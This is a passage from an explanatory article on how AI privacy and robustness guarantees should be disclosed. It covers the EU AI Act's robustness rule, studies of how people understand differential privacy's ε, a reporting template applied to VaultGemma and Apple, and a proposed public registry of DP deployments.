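Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, take measures against attacks such as adversarial examples. These requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

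The article doesn't define a perturbation set. A certificate that a screening program will give the same answer after any three single-word edits could be useful evidence about one kind of attack. It wouldn't cover an applicant who describes the same experience in entirely different words. It could also conflict with the law's accuracy requirement, since three edits can change "no criminal convictions" into a statement that should affect the decision. The certified digit classifier had the same problem. A regulator would need to know which changes the certificate covers and whether those changes should leave the answer the same.

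### What do people understand about differential privacy?

People who decide whether to share their data usually see at most a short description of DP. In *"I need a better description"* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people about such descriptions. People cared about the kinds of leaks that DP can prevent, and they were more willing to share information when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions in common use gave them inconsistent expectations, some of which could be wrong for a particular system. For example, DP hides a person's data from the company only if the noise is added before the company receives it.

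Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues tested ways to explain ε in a study of 963 people, *What Are the Chances?* (2023). Explanations based on odds worked better than examples of possible outputs, and better than a standard description that left out ε. People who were told about ε were also less willing to share their data when the protection was weaker, so they could use the number in a decision.

These results support describing ε in terms of odds, but they don't solve the problem of explaining the unit of protection. Someone could correctly understand the odds for ε = 2 and still assume that they apply to all the data about them, when for VaultGemma they apply to the presence of one sequence. A public explanation would therefore have to cover both the odds and the unit. A useful study would test whether people notice when a description changes "person" to "sequence" but keeps the same ε.

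### What should a disclosure state?

Ponomareva and colleagues included a template for reporting DP guarantees in their 2023 guide, *How to DP-fy ML*. It asks developers to state:

- who has to be trusted with the original data
- which uses of the data the guarantee covers, such as one training run or the earlier tuning as well
- whether it covers only the final model or also the intermediate results
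- the privacy unit and the neighbour relation
- ε and δ, or the equivalent in another form of DP
- the method of privacy accounting, its assumptions and whether the training run met them

It also encourages developers to publish their code where possible. The table applies the main items to VaultGemma and to Apple's 2025 post:

| Item | VaultGemma | Apple's 2025 post |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the noise | Google, during training | Each user's device |
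| What the guarantee covers | Pretraining | Devices' answers about prompts and emails |
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Not stated |
| Neighbour relation | A blank replaces one sequence | Not stated |
| ε and δ | ≤ 2.0 and ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Not stated |
| Sampling assumption | Independent draws | Not stated |

In *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, Dreben calls Google's statement unusually explicit for a public model release, but found that several details an outsider would need to review the privacy accounting weren't public. Help Net Security reported that external reviewers had independently verified the guarantee, but readers can't repeat such a check from the published information.

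A public registry would make disclosures easier to find and compare. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed one in 2019, in a paper subtitled *Expose Your Epsilons!* The OpenDP project at Harvard and its partners announced a working version in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST proposed hosting it. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) describes the information it should collect and how editors would check it. One aim is to let regulators judge a new use of differential privacy against earlier ones.

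As of March 2026, the registry's organisers were still revising the proposal in response to public comments, according to OpenDP's *References and resources*. NIST planned to launch its registry around August, according to slides by Howarth from the same year. The registry's design draws heavily on *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, a 2025 paper for which Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan tried out a prototype with people who use DP in their work.

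A registry can establish useful norms only if it compares guarantees of the same kind. If it sorted entries by ε alone, a company could move up the list by choosing a smaller unit. Howarth hopes that comparison will encourage organisations to strengthen their protections, but for that the registry would have to group entries by unit and convert daily or per-item budgets to a common period, as Desfontaines did for Apple.

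When the data is text, developers should also say how they divided documents into units, how many units a typical document or user fills, and how often the training program could repeat the same text. They should list the parts of the system that the guarantee leaves out, such as the tokenizer or later fine-tuning. For a robustness certificate, they should report the perturbation set and give evidence that the permitted changes shouldn't alter the answer. For provable unlearning, they should report the forget set, how they found it, and which retrained model the proof uses for comparison.

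Most readers will see only a sentence or two about a guarantee, so those sentences should state the unit it protects and its main limit. For VaultGemma, they could read: "Google limited how much any one sequence of about 770 words could affect this model. The protection is weaker for longer texts and for information that appears in several places, and it does not cover data that other developers add later."
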